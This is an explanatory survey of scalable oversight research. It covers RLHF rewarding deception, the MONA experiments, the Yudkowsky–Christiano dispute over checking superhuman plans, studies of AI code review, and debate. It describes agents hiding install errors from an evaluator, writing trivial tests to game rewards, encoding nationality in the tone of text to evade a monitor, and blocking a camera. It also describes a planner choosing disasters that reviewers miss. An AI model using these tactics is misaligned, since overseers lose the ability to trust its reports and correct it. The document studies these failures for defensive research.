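Training on these judgements favours the behaviour with the highest average G_obs, which need not have the highest average G.

Lang and colleagues name two ways this can go wrong. In *deceptive inflation*, the agent gets a better rating by making the evaluator overestimate its work more than they would have overestimated the best behaviour. In *overjustification*, the agent keeps the evaluator from underestimating its work, but doing so makes the result worse. A doctoral student overjustifies if they spend a whole weekly meeting proving how hard they worked and leave no time to discuss what to do next. The researchers proved that at least one of these failures must occur if training favours a suboptimal behaviour over an optimal one. The proof assumes unlimited feedback, evaluators whose choices follow the usual preference formula, and that the same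 history always looks the same to the evaluator.

Their main example is an agent that installs software while the evaluator reads a log. Installing a graphics driver is worth 1. The agent can then try to install CUDA, a package for running calculations on graphics chips, which is worth 10 if it works and −5 if it fails. By adding `2>/dev/null` to the command, the agent can throw away any error messages. Suppose a hidden failure is worth −6, the installation works half the time, and the log mentions only the driver. The evaluator thinks there is a 10% chance that the agent hid a failure and a 90% chance that it stopped after the driver, so they value this log at 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (1 − 6) = 0.4. The averages are then:

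| What the agent does | True value | Value to the evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Stops after the driver | 1 | 0.4 |
| Tries CUDA and shows any errors | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Tries CUDA and hides any errors | 3 | 5.7 |

With these values, training would favour hiding the errors unless the evaluator thought a silent log was more than 83% likely to conceal a failure.

Making the evaluator more suspicious can create a different problem. Suppose CUDA installs successfully only 20% of the time and the evaluator is 90% sure that a silent log means a hidden failure. The best choice is to stop after installing the driver, which is worth 1, but this leaves a silent log, which the evaluator values at −4.4. Trying CUDA openly is worth −1 on average, and the evaluator values it correctly. Training would then favour a pointless attempt to install CUDA just to show that nothing was hidden, which is called overjustification.

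### Allowing for what evaluators believe

If the trouble comes from mistaken beliefs, trainers could try to correct for them. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) starts from a 2017 experiment in which a simulated robot hand had to grasp a ball. Evaluators watched videos and sometimes praised the hand when it hovered between the camera and the ball, which looked like a grasp. Trainers who took the praise at face value would reward hovering. If they knew that the evaluators had believed the hand was holding the ball, they could conclude that grasping was good and reward that instead.

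Lang and Forré describe a belief as a list of features, each with a strength. The rating is

Rating = Σ (strength the evaluator believes a feature has) × (value of that feature)

If trainers know what an evaluator believes a video shows, they can infer the evaluator's values from the ratings and apply those values to the features that were actually present. For example, if the evaluator gives 10 points to a video that they believe shows only a grasp, then a grasp is worth 10 points and hovering earns none.

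Sometimes the ratings don't determine how much the evaluator values each feature. Suppose the evaluator always believes that a grasped ball is also undamaged and gives each such video 10 points. The grasp could be worth 10 and the lack of damage 0, or the other way round. The evaluator's rating of a video of an undamaged ball lying on the table would show which is right. Lang and Forré prove that one can recover the values when the evaluator's beliefs are varied enough that together they cover all the mixtures of features that can occur.

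Lang and colleagues had earlier found the same kind of ambiguity in the CUDA example. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent discarded error messages, so it is impossible to learn from any number of ratings how much the evaluator would mind the difference. In four small simulations, training that accounted for the evaluator's beliefs found the best behaviour three times, while ordinary training never did. The researchers attributed one of the three successes to luck.

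Nobody could write down every feature a real person thinks about, so Lang and Forré suggest using a large AI model to supply a broad set of features from which the person's own could be built. They haven't tested this. Even if trainers use their method to learn that a grasp is worth 10 points, they still need a way to tell whether the hand in a given video is holding the ball.

### An early experiment and its faults

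For a time, the best-known evidence that RLHF teaches models to fool real people was *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024). The researchers trained one small model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs. Thirty-five evaluators had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each program.

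Training raised the share of outputs that people approved by 6.0 to 14.3 percentage points, while the share that was correct barely changed. Wrong outputs became harder to spot. On the reading task, the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with a reward model designed for the task, and from 46.7% to 70.2% with a general reward model. For programs, where the reward came from passing two simple tests, it rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. The trained models backed wrong answers with more convincing invented evidence, and wrote tangled programs that passed the few tests people ran.

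Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later cast doubt on the reading results in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They examined the code and found that the software had cut the passages so short that 86% to 88% of the questions could no longer be answered from them. The reward models didn't receive the passages at all. Under these conditions, a model can't learn to answer correctly and can raise its score only by sounding convincing.

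Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model, a newer language model and the full passages. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the passages short again, the newer model learned little, but its accuracy didn't fall as its reward rose. They didn't repeat the tests with human evaluators or retrain the programming model, although they found that the software had also cut about a third of the programming problems short. They think RLHF can reward a model for misleading people, but that the original figures probably exaggerate how much it did.

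That criticism doesn't apply to the shopping study, where the chatbot had all the facts and the customer lacked them, as customers usually do. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) studies a related problem, models learning to agree too readily with their users, and gives conditions under which a bias in the preference data passes into the reward model and then into behaviour.

### Rewarding a step for its promise

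Showing evaluators the results seems the obvious answer, but some researchers at Google DeepMind recommend the opposite. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, worry about agents that take many steps, where an early step can make a later reward easier to get in a way nobody intended. Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards the early step for this. For step *i*, it favours the action with the highest

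*r*ᵢ + expected value of (γ*r*ᵢ₊₁ + γ²*r*ᵢ₊₂ + …)

where each *r* is the reward at one step. Their method, whose full name is Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, replaces everything after the first term:

*r*ᵢ + *A*ᵢ

Here *A*ᵢ is an overseer's forecast of how useful the action will be for the rest of the task. The overseer makes this forecast without seeing the outcome. The agent can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways that look promising to the overseer.

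The first experiment used Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. The model had to write ten tests for a programming problem and then a program that passed them. A second copy of Gemini checked that the tests were valid and correct, but did not check whether they covered the whole problem. Suppose the task is to decide whether a triangle has two equal sides. Ten triangles with two equal sides make ten correct tests, and a program that always answers "yes" passes them all. Ordinary training led the model to write such easy tests. Its measured reward was high, but its programs did badly on better tests that the researchers had held back. Training with MONA produced a lower measured reward but better programs.

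Suppose easy and thorough tests both score 0.9 for correctness, but the program that follows scores 1.0 on easy tests and 0.6 on thorough ones. The totals, ignoring any discount, are 1.9 and 1.5. Ordinary training credits the test-writing step with the total, so it pushes the model towards easy tests. MONA credits that step only with its own score, which is 0.9 in both cases, so it gives no push either way.

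In the second experiment, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then accepted or rejected the loan using only the rewritten text. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. In the made-up data, cash flow pointed to the correct decision 70% of the time and nationality 100%. After ordinary training, the model's decisions were more accurate than they could have been without nationality, though the monitor found almost no mentions of it. The model had learned to convey nationality through the tone of the rewritten text. It described a Welsh teacher's finances favourably, and identical finances more doubtfully when the teacher was English. When the researchers changed only the nationality on an application, the decision often changed. After MONA training it didn't, and the model was about as accurate as it could be without using nationality.

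The third experiment was a simple game in which an agent had to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the game when it detected the box going in. An agent that planned far enough ahead used a box to block the camera's view and collected the reward twice. The MONA agent pushed in one box, as intended.

### What a poor forecast costs

The overseer's forecasts in the first two experiments were crude, covering only whether the tests were correct or whether the summary named a nationality. These were enough because the task itself gave the model a good reason to do the second step well. In the box game, the researchers started with forecasts based on the desired behaviour and added random errors. As the errors grew, the agent that looked only one step ahead failed more often. Letting it plan a few more steps ahead restored its performance, but planning too far brought back the trick with the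 camera. Even with large errors, the researchers could find a planning length in between that worked.

An overseer's forecasts can be too low or too high. Suppose an agent has three possible next steps, truly worth 10, 6 and −5 to the rest of the task. If the overseer doesn't see why the first is useful and forecasts 4, MONA favours the second and loses 4 points. If the overseer also overrates the third and forecasts 9, MONA favours that one and loses 15. Later outcomes don't correct the mistake, because MONA deliberately doesn't use them.

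Farquhar and colleagues openly accept the first kind of loss. Their example is the Go program AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. The best players thought AlphaGo's move 37 in the second game was a blunder, but later considered it brilliant. No overseer would have approved it in advance, so an agent trained with MONA would probably never have learned to play it. The rules of Go determine who has won, so there is no reason to give up such moves. But when a reward can be wrong, a baffling move that scores well may be a discovery or an exploit, and the overseer may be unable to tell which.

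MONA doesn't necessarily limit an agent to what the overseer could do alone. If the forecast correctly gives the value of taking each action and then letting an expert take over, the trained agent provably does at least as well as the expert. It can improve on each of the expert's choices, though it never learns to rely on a plan the expert couldn't finish.

### Which failure does each remedy prevent?

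Three of the cases above come out differently depending on whether the reward follows the forecast or the result.

| What the model does | Rewarded for the forecast? | Rewarded for the result? |
|---|---|---|
| Falsely claims that a television has 8K | Yes, if the customer believes it | No |
| Hides nationality in the tone of a loan summary | No | Yes, the decisions are more accurate |
| Plays AlphaGo's 37th move | No | Yes, it helps to win |

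A chatbot that gives one answer takes only one step, so MONA amounts to ordinary foresight feedback and rewards the false claim about the television. Farquhar and colleagues say their method can't stop a model from telling people what they want to hear. Hindsight feedback can, because the customer gives it after finding out what the television is like.

With the loan summaries, feedback based on results causes the problem. In a further test, the researchers based approval of each summary on the decision that a separate, unchanging copy of the model then made. The summaries soon conveyed nationality through their tone again. The researchers warn that this can happen even with an honest forecast of the results, if the overseer delegates the forecasting. For instance, traders in a prediction market might notice the hidden signal and correctly bet that the summary would lead to a high score,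 and the overseer would approve it without knowing why.

Liang and colleagues argue, in partial defence, that mistakes in a simulated result do no great harm because they don't depend on what the chatbot wrote, so the chatbot can't exploit them. This is reasonable for advice, since describing a television doesn't change it. The argument is much weaker for an agent, because the agent's output is what is being simulated. If the simulator overlooked side effects, an agent that changed the version of Python for a whole computer would get full marks, and training would favour exactly the actions whose harm the simulator missed.

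Raters can get some of the benefit of hindsight without seeing outcomes, because much of what the shoppers learned afterwards was already true before they bought anything. A rater with the television's specification sheet could have caught the false claim. MONA allows this, since it lets an overseer use any information about the present and excludes only what the agent's action led to. Farquhar and colleagues favour keeping outcomes out of the reward, making each step small enough to judge, and giving the overseer better help in judging it. That works when the missing fact is already available, but a specification sheet won't show whether the customer will still be glad of the television in a year, so someone has to forecast that or wait to find out.

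## Can people judge the plans of a more capable planner?

A rater with a specification sheet could have caught the false claim about the television, because the missing fact was available and easy to understand. Suppose instead that a model writes a 400-page plan for wiping out malaria, and the plan depends on facts about mosquitoes that no biologist knows. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that people can't tell by reading such a plan whether it would be safe to carry out. Paul Christiano, one of the researchers who developed RLHF, thinks Yudkowsky is probably wrong. If Yudkowsky is right, people can't make a powerful AI system safe just by having it propose plans and approving the ones that look good.

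### The argument in *AGI Ruin*

Yudkowsky makes his case in *AGI Ruin* (2022), an essay on the website of MIRI that lists reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone. Four of its numbered points concern the judging of plans. Together they amount to this argument:

1. A capable planner considers options that people don't, and people can't work out all the consequences of its outputs in their heads (point 28).
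2. The outputs take effect through the real world, which people know only in part (point 29).
3. If people couldn't have made the plan themselves, it works because the planner knows something they don't, if only that these actions lead to the result they want (point 30).
4. People therefore can't establish by inspection that the results will be good.

Point 36 adds the example of an air conditioner, which compresses a vapour, making it hot, and lets the heat escape outdoors until the vapour turns to liquid. The liquid then passes through a narrow valve into a coil at lower pressure, where it evaporates and takes heat from the room. Someone in the thirteenth century who saw a correct drawing of the machine could follow every pipe but still wouldn't understand why the air comes out cold, because the design relies on laws of physics they had never heard of. Yudkowsky calls a design like this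 "magic". He expects more magic in areas that people understand poorly, such as the human mind, and perhaps none in a game as simple as noughts and crosses.

He is mainly concerned with what he calls a *pivotal act*, an action large enough to stop anyone else from building a dangerous AI. He would accept a system that could carry out such an act with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. He isn't asking for certainty that it will go well, so pointing out that evaluators can manage without certainty doesn't answer him.

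### Options that people never considered

An evaluator doesn't need to examine the options the planner rejected. Someone given a train route from Leeds to Naples can check that each train exists and that there is time for each change, without looking at the millions of other routes. The route will get them there, even if a faster one exists. The planner's wider search makes it hard for people to tell whether a plan is the best available, but that matters less than whether it is good.

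A wide search can do harm in another way. Suppose one in 10,000 of the plans that look excellent to reviewers would end in disaster. If the planner picks one at random, the risk is 0.01%. But a planner that examines 100,000 of them will find about ten that would end in disaster. If those ten look slightly better than the rest, and the planner picks whatever looks best, the reviewers will approve a disastrous plan. A planner that picks the plan with the best *results* would use the same search to avoid all ten. How much people should worry about the options they haven't seen therefore depends on what the planner is trying to achieve.

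### A world that people only partly know

People also have only partial knowledge of the world when they judge one another's plans. Engineers who approve a bridge don't know every crack in the rock beneath it, but they can still judge the plan because they only need to predict whether the bridge will stand. Effects that nobody can foresee give no reason to prefer one plan to another, so partial knowledge is dangerous mainly when the planner can foresee an important effect that the evaluator can't.

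How much this matters also depends on the kind of output. Yudkowsky's premise is true of both a Lean proof and a plan to reform a country's pensions, in the sense that people know only part of the world. But it matters very little when evaluating the proof, because the proof's validity doesn't depend on what the world is like. The pension plan's effects depend on the decisions of millions of people over decades.

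### Facts that only the planner knows

The argument depends most on the claim that people lack the facts that make the plan work. They certainly lack these facts before they read the plan, or they could have written it themselves. But they may be able to learn the facts from the plan.

The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis is a good test, because human experts had missed the idea behind it since 1999. People who couldn't have produced the proof came to understand it within weeks. According to a *China Science Daily* report, *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设* (许, 2026), Russell Impagliazzo, who had proposed the hypothesis with Mohan Paturi, found the first version OpenAI sent him completely unreadable. He and Paturi joined a team under Ryan Williams of MIT, which produced a clearer version before OpenAI published anything. Within days, according to Computational Complexity, Ryan O'Donnell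 and Shiva Kintali had posted proofs that aimed for simplicity instead of the fastest possible algorithm. By the end of November there was an even simpler refutation, which Cook (2026) describes in *An elementary refutation of ETH*.

They had advantages that readers of the malaria plan would lack. Lean had already confirmed the proof, so they could take as long as they needed to understand it. A proof also contains everything that makes it valid. If the malaria plan relies on a new claim about mosquitoes, an explanation can make the claim clear, but people still have to find out whether it is true.

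People can sometimes test a plan's unfamiliar claims easily. European alchemists of the thirteenth century knew how to distil alcohol, so the reader of the air conditioner's design could have put some on one hand and felt it cool as it evaporated. That would have made the strangest part of the machine believable. But if a plan needs 50 new claims to be true, and people test each one until they are 98% sure of it, the chance that all 50 are true is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%, assuming that the errors are independent. The plan may also depend on a fact that the planner never mentions, which nobody would think to test.

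Yudkowsky writes that an AI is much weaker than humans in some area if people can fully understand all the effects of its actions there in advance. That sets the standard too high. Nobody understands all the effects of a human engineer's plan either, and many chess players can follow a grandmaster's winning combination that they could never have found. His premises support the narrower conclusion that inspection is unreliable when a plan rests on many unfamiliar facts in an area that people understand poorly. The plans he has in mind would probably fit that description.

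### Is checking easier than producing?

Paul Christiano's *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) lists disagreements, most of them without argument. In disagreement 19, he writes that verification is much easier than generation in virtually every area of research and development. For example, a chemist may spend years looking for a catalyst, but a colleague can measure in an afternoon how well it works.

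Christiano also rejects the idea that safety requires a pivotal act. He thinks AI systems could make the world safer through many smaller contributions, such as research on making other AI systems safe, and that people could check each one separately. He expects the first AI systems capable of very large projects to work by combining skills learned from small tasks with quick feedback. He adds that the ease of checking isn't central to his hopes, so his other plans could still work if he is wrong about it.

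John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, thinks Christiano is badly wrong. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), he writes that if he researched his keyboard, desk, chair or refrigerator in depth, he would usually find that it made his life worse in some way he hadn't noticed and would gladly have paid to avoid. For example, he has many times got a sore neck at his desk and worked out only after some examination that the position of the chair, desk or screen was making him hold it at an awkward angle. Manufacturers have little reason to fix faults that buyers don't notice. Wentworth expects people who delegate safety research to AI to get work with the same kind of hidden faults.

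Several people replied that he had answered a different claim. It is much easier to tell that a chair is comfortable than to build one, and easier to see that a bottle doesn't leak than to make one. According to one reply, a refrigerator's hidden faults would count against Christiano's claim only if building a better refrigerator from scratch were easier than finding those faults.

Checking work can be much easier than doing it and still be too hard for the evaluator. Suppose a job takes 10,000 hours to do and 1,000 hours to check. Checking is ten times easier, but a reviewer with one afternoon will still miss most of what is wrong. Christiano's comparison shows that delegation can save a great deal of work, but not that the people who delegate will do as much checking as they need.

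In some cases, checking work is no easier than doing it. Wentworth imagines paying a contractor to write part of an app in C. He would want to know whether the code does what he wants and whether it has security holes. To use formal verification, he would have to specify what he wants so precisely that it would take at least as much work as writing the program. One commenter added that a programmer can stick to methods they understand, whereas a reviewer has to deal with whatever the programmer used.

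Wentworth's best reply, later in the discussion, was that he doesn't need most properties of an AI system to be hard to check, because one is enough if people's survival depends on it. He suggested two such properties, whether the system is strategically deceiving people and whether it is building another AI. A commenter objected that deception takes many forms and that people can test for some of them, which would at least give them evidence about the rest. The two seem to disagree mainly about how much a few successful tests should reassure anyone.

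### The analogy with NP problems

One commenter asked Wentworth whether he still believed that P is different from NP. P and NP are classes of problem in theoretical computer science, and people often use them to explain why checking a solution should be easier than producing one.

A yes-or-no problem is in *NP* if every "yes" has a proof that a computer can check in *polynomial time*, meaning the number of steps is at most some fixed power of the size of the problem. One example is 3-SAT, which asks whether each variable can be set to true or false so that every condition in a list is satisfied. With 100 variables and 400 conditions of three variables each, a computer can check a proposed solution by looking up at most 1,200 values. Finding a solution by trying every combination could take 2¹⁰⁰ attempts, or about 10³⁰. A problem is in *P* if a computer can *solve* it in polynomial time.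 Most researchers believe that 3-SAT and many other NP problems are not in P, but nobody has proved it.

The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis has narrowed the gap between checking and finding. The hypothesis implied, for instance, that it takes exponential time to find the largest group of mutual acquaintances among *n* people. Any book or article that gives this as a reason to think the problem is hard now needs a different one. Computational Complexity also reports a more general consequence, which Bernardo Subercaseaux pointed out. If a standard type of idealised computer can check a proposed solution in *T* steps, then a computer can find the answer in a number of steps whose exponent is at most a constant multiple of

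*T* × (log log *T*)³ / √(log *T*)

The obvious method, trying every possible solution, has an exponent proportional to *T*. The new exponent grows more slowly, so for very large problems, finding a solution is easier than many people had assumed.

Finding a solution with the new algorithm is still far slower than checking one. Popular AI (2026), in *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?*, notes that the result doesn't establish that P equals NP, and Szeider calculated that the algorithm makes no difference on any problem that a real computer could store. The analogy therefore still holds in practice, but the stronger claim that finding solutions must take exponential time is now doubtful.

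The analogy has another weakness. A "yes" answer always has a short proof, but nobody knows a general way to prove briefly that no choice of true or false satisfies the conditions. Safety claims are usually negative in this way, such as "no message will make this program reveal a password". Someone who finds such a message can quickly disprove the claim by sending it, but a week of searching without finding one is only some evidence that the claim is true. This is one reason to have other people or AI systems look for flaws and show them to the evaluator, as in debate.

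### Questions with no such test

For many practical questions, nobody can write a quick check of the answer. Wentworth, for example, wants the refrigerator that is best for him according to his own long-term values, but he has no idea how to write a program that would recognise it. He couldn't even rely on a mathematical proof that a certain model was best, because he doesn't understand his values well enough to tell whether the proof described them correctly.

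A commenter pointed out that the trouble isn't a lack of computing power. If someone could write a formula that scored refrigerators by those values, a computer could score every one on the market and pick the best almost immediately. The problem would then be in the complexity class P. But the formula would have to include both the chance of each later state, P(*w*′ | *w*, do(*y*)), and its value, V(*w*′), whereas an NP checker needs only the problem and the proposed solution.

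Wentworth also imagines reading in a paper that a certain protein controls inflammation after skull surgery. A reader can look for suspicious statistics or invented data, but the paper alone doesn't contain enough information to show whether the result is true. Similarly, a reader can't tell from a proposal whether a new medicine will be safe after 20 years of use, or whether a pension reform will leave people better off, though someone may find out eventually.

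### Reading a plan and trying it

The thirteenth-century reader couldn't tell from the drawing that the machine would cool a room, but would have known within minutes if someone had built it and switched it on. Most of the experience Christiano appeals to comes from trials like this, since researchers usually find out whether a catalyst or an engine works by running it. Yudkowsky's points are about judging a plan before anyone carries it out. It is quite possible that trials are usually easy, as Christiano's argument requires, and that inspection is often hopeless, as Yudkowsky's argument requires.

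A trial can also miss the most important effect. In the 1930s manufacturers began to fill refrigerators with chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which were neither poisonous nor flammable, unlike several earlier refrigerants. Owners could tell at once that the new machines worked. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland figured out that CFCs rise into the upper atmosphere and destroy the ozone that protects people from ultraviolet light. No trial of a single refrigerator could have revealed this, because one refrigerator's effect on the ozone layer was far too small to measure.

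Even when a trial plainly fails, it may not show why. Wentworth describes a product that works only if all 100 people on the project do their jobs correctly. The company launches it once, and it fails. Suppose each person had a 99% chance of getting their part right, independently of the others, so the product had a 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%, chance of working. The failure raises the chance that any particular worker made a mistake only from 1% to 1.6%. People learn almost nothing about each worker from the failure, though a success would have shown that all 100 parts were right.

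Some questions take longer to settle by trial than others. Another commenter on Wentworth's post, a programmer, can review a colleague's finished code change much faster than write it. The commenter has to watch people use the new feature for a few months to learn whether it was worth building. It may never become clear whether the company was right to go in that direction.

### Rejecting bad plans and recognising the best one

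Wentworth complains that he can't recognise the best household goods, but for safety it may be enough to reject the worst plans. Suppose a planner proposes 1,000 plans, of which 900 are good and 100 would be disastrous. A cautious reviewer rejects 95% of the disastrous plans and also half of the good ones, because many of those look strange too. The reviewer therefore approves 450 good plans and 5 disastrous ones. This reduces the share of disastrous plans from 10% to 1.1%, even though the reviewer can't tell which of the 450 good plans is best.

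That result would be good for plans to tidy up a spreadsheet, but five disasters are far too many if each would kill millions of people. The reviewer could reject more plans, but a stricter reviewer would tend to reject the most powerful ones first, because they are likely to be among the strangest, like AlphaGo's 37th move. Yudkowsky argues that harmlessness isn't enough, since a sponge is harmless too. He thinks a pivotal act, which would prevent anyone else from building a dangerous AI, needs a plan too powerful for people to check. Christiano answers that many modest contributions that people can check could add up to enough. If he is right, reviewers can reject many plans and still approve enough useful ones.

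### Errors chosen to escape notice

These figures assume that the reviewer is as likely to catch one disastrous plan as another. That is reasonable if the planner makes honest mistakes. But a planner that wanted to cause harm, and knew the reviewer well, would propose only disasters from the 5% that the reviewer misses. All 100 would get through, along with the 450 good plans, so 18% of the approved plans would be disastrous. The company would have done better to skip the review and pick from the original 1,000 plans, of which 10% were disastrous.

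A second reviewer helps much less against deliberate errors than against honest mistakes. If two people each independently miss 5% of honest mistakes, both miss only 0.25%. But they may have the same training and blind spots, and a hostile planner would look for those blind spots. A commenter on Wentworth's post gave the example of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that looked like an excellent investment to professional investors until it collapsed in 2022.

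The planner's errors can become hard to find even if it has no hostile purpose. Developers who train a model on reviewers' approval reward the mistakes that reviewers miss and penalise the ones they catch, as happened with the chatbot that claimed a television had 8K resolution.

Yudkowsky adds that people can't rely on a system's behaviour to reveal what it might want to hide, including how capable it is. Christiano replies that researchers can study this kind of deception in advance, in systems too weak to do much damage. Researchers can create examples of it, but it is harder to know whether a method that exposes deception in a weak system would also work on a strong one. If a model can foresee a result that its evaluators can't, the evaluators might also try to elicit its prediction.

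### When a trial can't be undone

Suppose a plan has a chance *p* of success. Success is worth *g*, and failure costs *L*. The plan is worth trying, compared with doing nothing, if

*p* × *g* > (1 − *p*) × *L*, or equivalently *p* > *L* / (*g* + *L*)

If success gains 10 and failure loses only 1, because someone can undo the change the next morning, the plan is worth trying at any chance of success above 9%. If nobody can undo it and failure loses 1,000, the chance has to be above 99%. An evaluator hardly needs to read the reversible plan, but needs very strong evidence before anyone tries the irreversible one, and can't get that evidence from the trial itself.

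Yudkowsky thinks most of the danger from AI comes from situations like the second. People can learn a great deal from systems that are too weak to kill them, he writes, but they can't learn from an error that kills everyone. They also can't make a thousand failed attempts at a pivotal act, since other people would notice. Christiano agrees that the first critical attempt has to succeed, but he thinks people can learn from experiments and failures before it. He thinks Yudkowsky often confuses having to succeed on that attempt with being unable to learn beforehand. Yudkowsky does accept that earlier systems provide information, so they disagree about how much of it applies to later ones. Yudkowsky expects some problems to appear for the first time in systems that are already dangerous, such as a system that behaves well until it has a real chance to overpower its operators. Christiano expects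 developers to train systems continuously as they become more capable, without any drastic jump.

Engineers often turn one large trial into a series of small ones. A software company can release a change to 1% of its users, wait a week and then release it to everyone. This works well for faults that affect each user separately, but it wouldn't have worked for CFCs, because their damage depended on the total amount in the atmosphere. That damage built up over decades, so governments had time to agree on a phase-out in 1987, and the ozone layer is recovering. If a plan's harm appeared only at full scale, and appeared quickly, people would not have time to respond.

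Christiano writes that people usually solve technical problems because failures force them to, but he concedes that companies can probably build valuable AI products without solving the problem of controlling far more capable systems. Successful trials of those products might then encourage companies to build the next system, even though the trials wouldn't show that it is safe.

### Code that passes its tests

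People have an unusually good chance of judging AI's work in software. Reviewers can read every line, run tests and usually undo a mistake. Programmers submit a change as a *pull request*, and the project's *maintainers* decide whether to merge it into the shared program. Several studies compare maintainers' decisions with the results of automatic tests.

In METR's *Research Update* (2025), an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects and passed the original human programmers' tests in 38% of its runs. METR staff reviewed 15 of its pull requests by hand and judged that none could be merged without changes. Four of the 15 had passed every test, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own, and one had a fault in its core function. The reviewers estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix a pull request that had passed, about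 a third of the time the original task had taken a human.

In a larger study by METR (2026), four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 pull requests by five models without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them. To measure how consistent the maintainers' decisions were, METR also gave them 47 human changes that the projects had already merged, and they accepted only 68%. Even after METR adjusted for this inconsistency, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI changes that passed the tests. Some rejections were for poor style, but others were because the change broke other code or didn't solve the problem.

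Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI points out that programmers write the tests in a pull request to confirm one particular change, so the tests may reject a different solution that works equally well. METR checked 27 of its problems for this and found it in one.

The maintainers' rejections show that expert inspection can find faults that tests miss. But the newest model in either study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and the agents had no chance to respond to comments as a human programmer would. The reviewers also understood the programs at least as well as the agents did, so their success is weak evidence that they could find a fault that depended on something they didn't know.

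### Changes that reviewers approved

*Merged, Not Measured* (2026) looks at the opposite mistake, which is accepting changes that don't help. It examined pull requests in which coding agents tried to make programs faster, and measured 30 that maintainers had merged. Nine brought no significant improvement or made the program slower. Nearly half changed what the program did on inputs that the tests never reached. When a change came with its own tests, those tests usually passed on the old code too, so they couldn't have shown that the change helped.

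Maintainers could have caught the nine failures without superhuman knowledge by timing the program before and after the change. The researchers suggest that maintainers ask for a measurement they can repeat. The study is good evidence that a plausible description can win approval even when a test would have been easy. If that happens with something as simple as speed, reviewers are unlikely to do better by reading alone when the claim is harder to understand.

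Reviewers also consider who wrote the code. In a survey for *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), programmers were less willing to accept AI-written changes than human ones without further explanation, even when both had passed automatic checks. The difference was largest for refactoring, which reorganises code without changing what it does; 146 people rated the AI's version lower and 21 rated it higher. More experienced reviewers showed no detectable difference. The survey recorded what people said they would accept, so it can't show whether their suspicion was justified, but it is sensible to ask for an explanation when they don't trust the code's author.

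Human reviewers are commenting less on the code they receive. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers public projects from 224 organisations, many of them AI developers. By June 2026, human comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of their early-2024 level for changes made with AI, and to 46% for other changes. Reviewers may be paying less attention, or the code may be better and need fewer comments. The comment count alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

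*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracks 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's head of technology told them to double their output with AI within a year. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The share of changes that developers later undid didn't rise.

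Human review didn't keep up with the number of pull requests, which roughly tripled. The number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had twice as many pull requests to handle. The share that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The share reviewed automatically by AI rose from about 19% to 84%.

He and colleagues see no sign of a sudden drop in quality, but can't rule out some loss of quality. Developers revert a change only if somebody notices a fault, and a program can become harder to maintain without any changes being reverted. In the two weeks after an AI-written change went in, its author was no more likely to submit a bug fix to the same code repository than a new feature. However, the researchers couldn't tell whether a fix concerned the same code. The company also chose which changes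 to label as AI-written, and these may have been the safer ones.

The steady share of reverts is weak evidence about whether people can inspect superhuman plans. By the end of the study, nearly a third of the changes went through without any human review, so careful reading alone can't explain the result. The result better fits what Christiano says about trials, since the company could put a change into use, see what broke and undo it. None of the changes was a plan the company could try only once.

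## Using AI systems to help people judge an output

The software company in that study eventually used AI to review most of its code changes. This is part of a wider aim that researchers call *scalable oversight*, which is to help a person, or a weaker but trusted model, supervise a system that is better at the task. An AI system can help by pointing out flaws in an output, breaking a hard question into easier ones, or arguing with another AI system in front of a judge.

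### Critiques, smaller questions and debate

A *critique* is a written account of what is wrong with an output. *AI written critiques help humans notice flaws*, an early OpenAI study, found that people noticed many more flaws in summaries with the help of critiques written by a model. OpenAI later trained a model called CriticGPT to find errors in ChatGPT's code. *Finding GPT‑4’s mistakes with GPT‑4* (OpenAI, 2024) reports that people who reviewed code with CriticGPT's help outperformed people without it 60% of the time, where 50% would mean no benefit. Such models also flag bugs that don't exist, so the reviewer has to check the critique too.

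*Decomposition* breaks a question into parts. To judge whether a plan would halve malaria deaths, for example, models could separately estimate how many bednets factories can make, how many families will hang them and how soon mosquitoes will become resistant. They could keep splitting these questions until a person can check the answers. In *iterated amplification*, which Paul Christiano and colleagues proposed in 2018, developers combine the answers to the easier questions and use the result to train a model on the hard one.

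In *debate*, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues also proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue for opposite answers, a judge picks the winner, and training rewards the winner. The hope is that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Debate could also save the judge a lot of work. Suppose one debater says that a billion-step calculation contains a mistake. It says which half contains the mistake, then which half of that half, and after 30 rounds the judge has only one step to check. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) finds that inspecting very little of a debate's transcript can be enough for a judge, even on complex tasks.

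Researchers usually compare debate with *consultancy*, in which a single model argues for an answer and replies to the judge's questions. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that people are in much the same position as this judge when they decide whether to accept a model's answer.

### A debate about lost customer records

Suppose a company is about to move two million customer records to a new database with a 6,000-line program that a model wrote. The manager who has to approve the move can't read the program but can look things up in the old database. One AI system, the defender, argues that the move will lose no records, and another, the challenger, argues that it will lose some.

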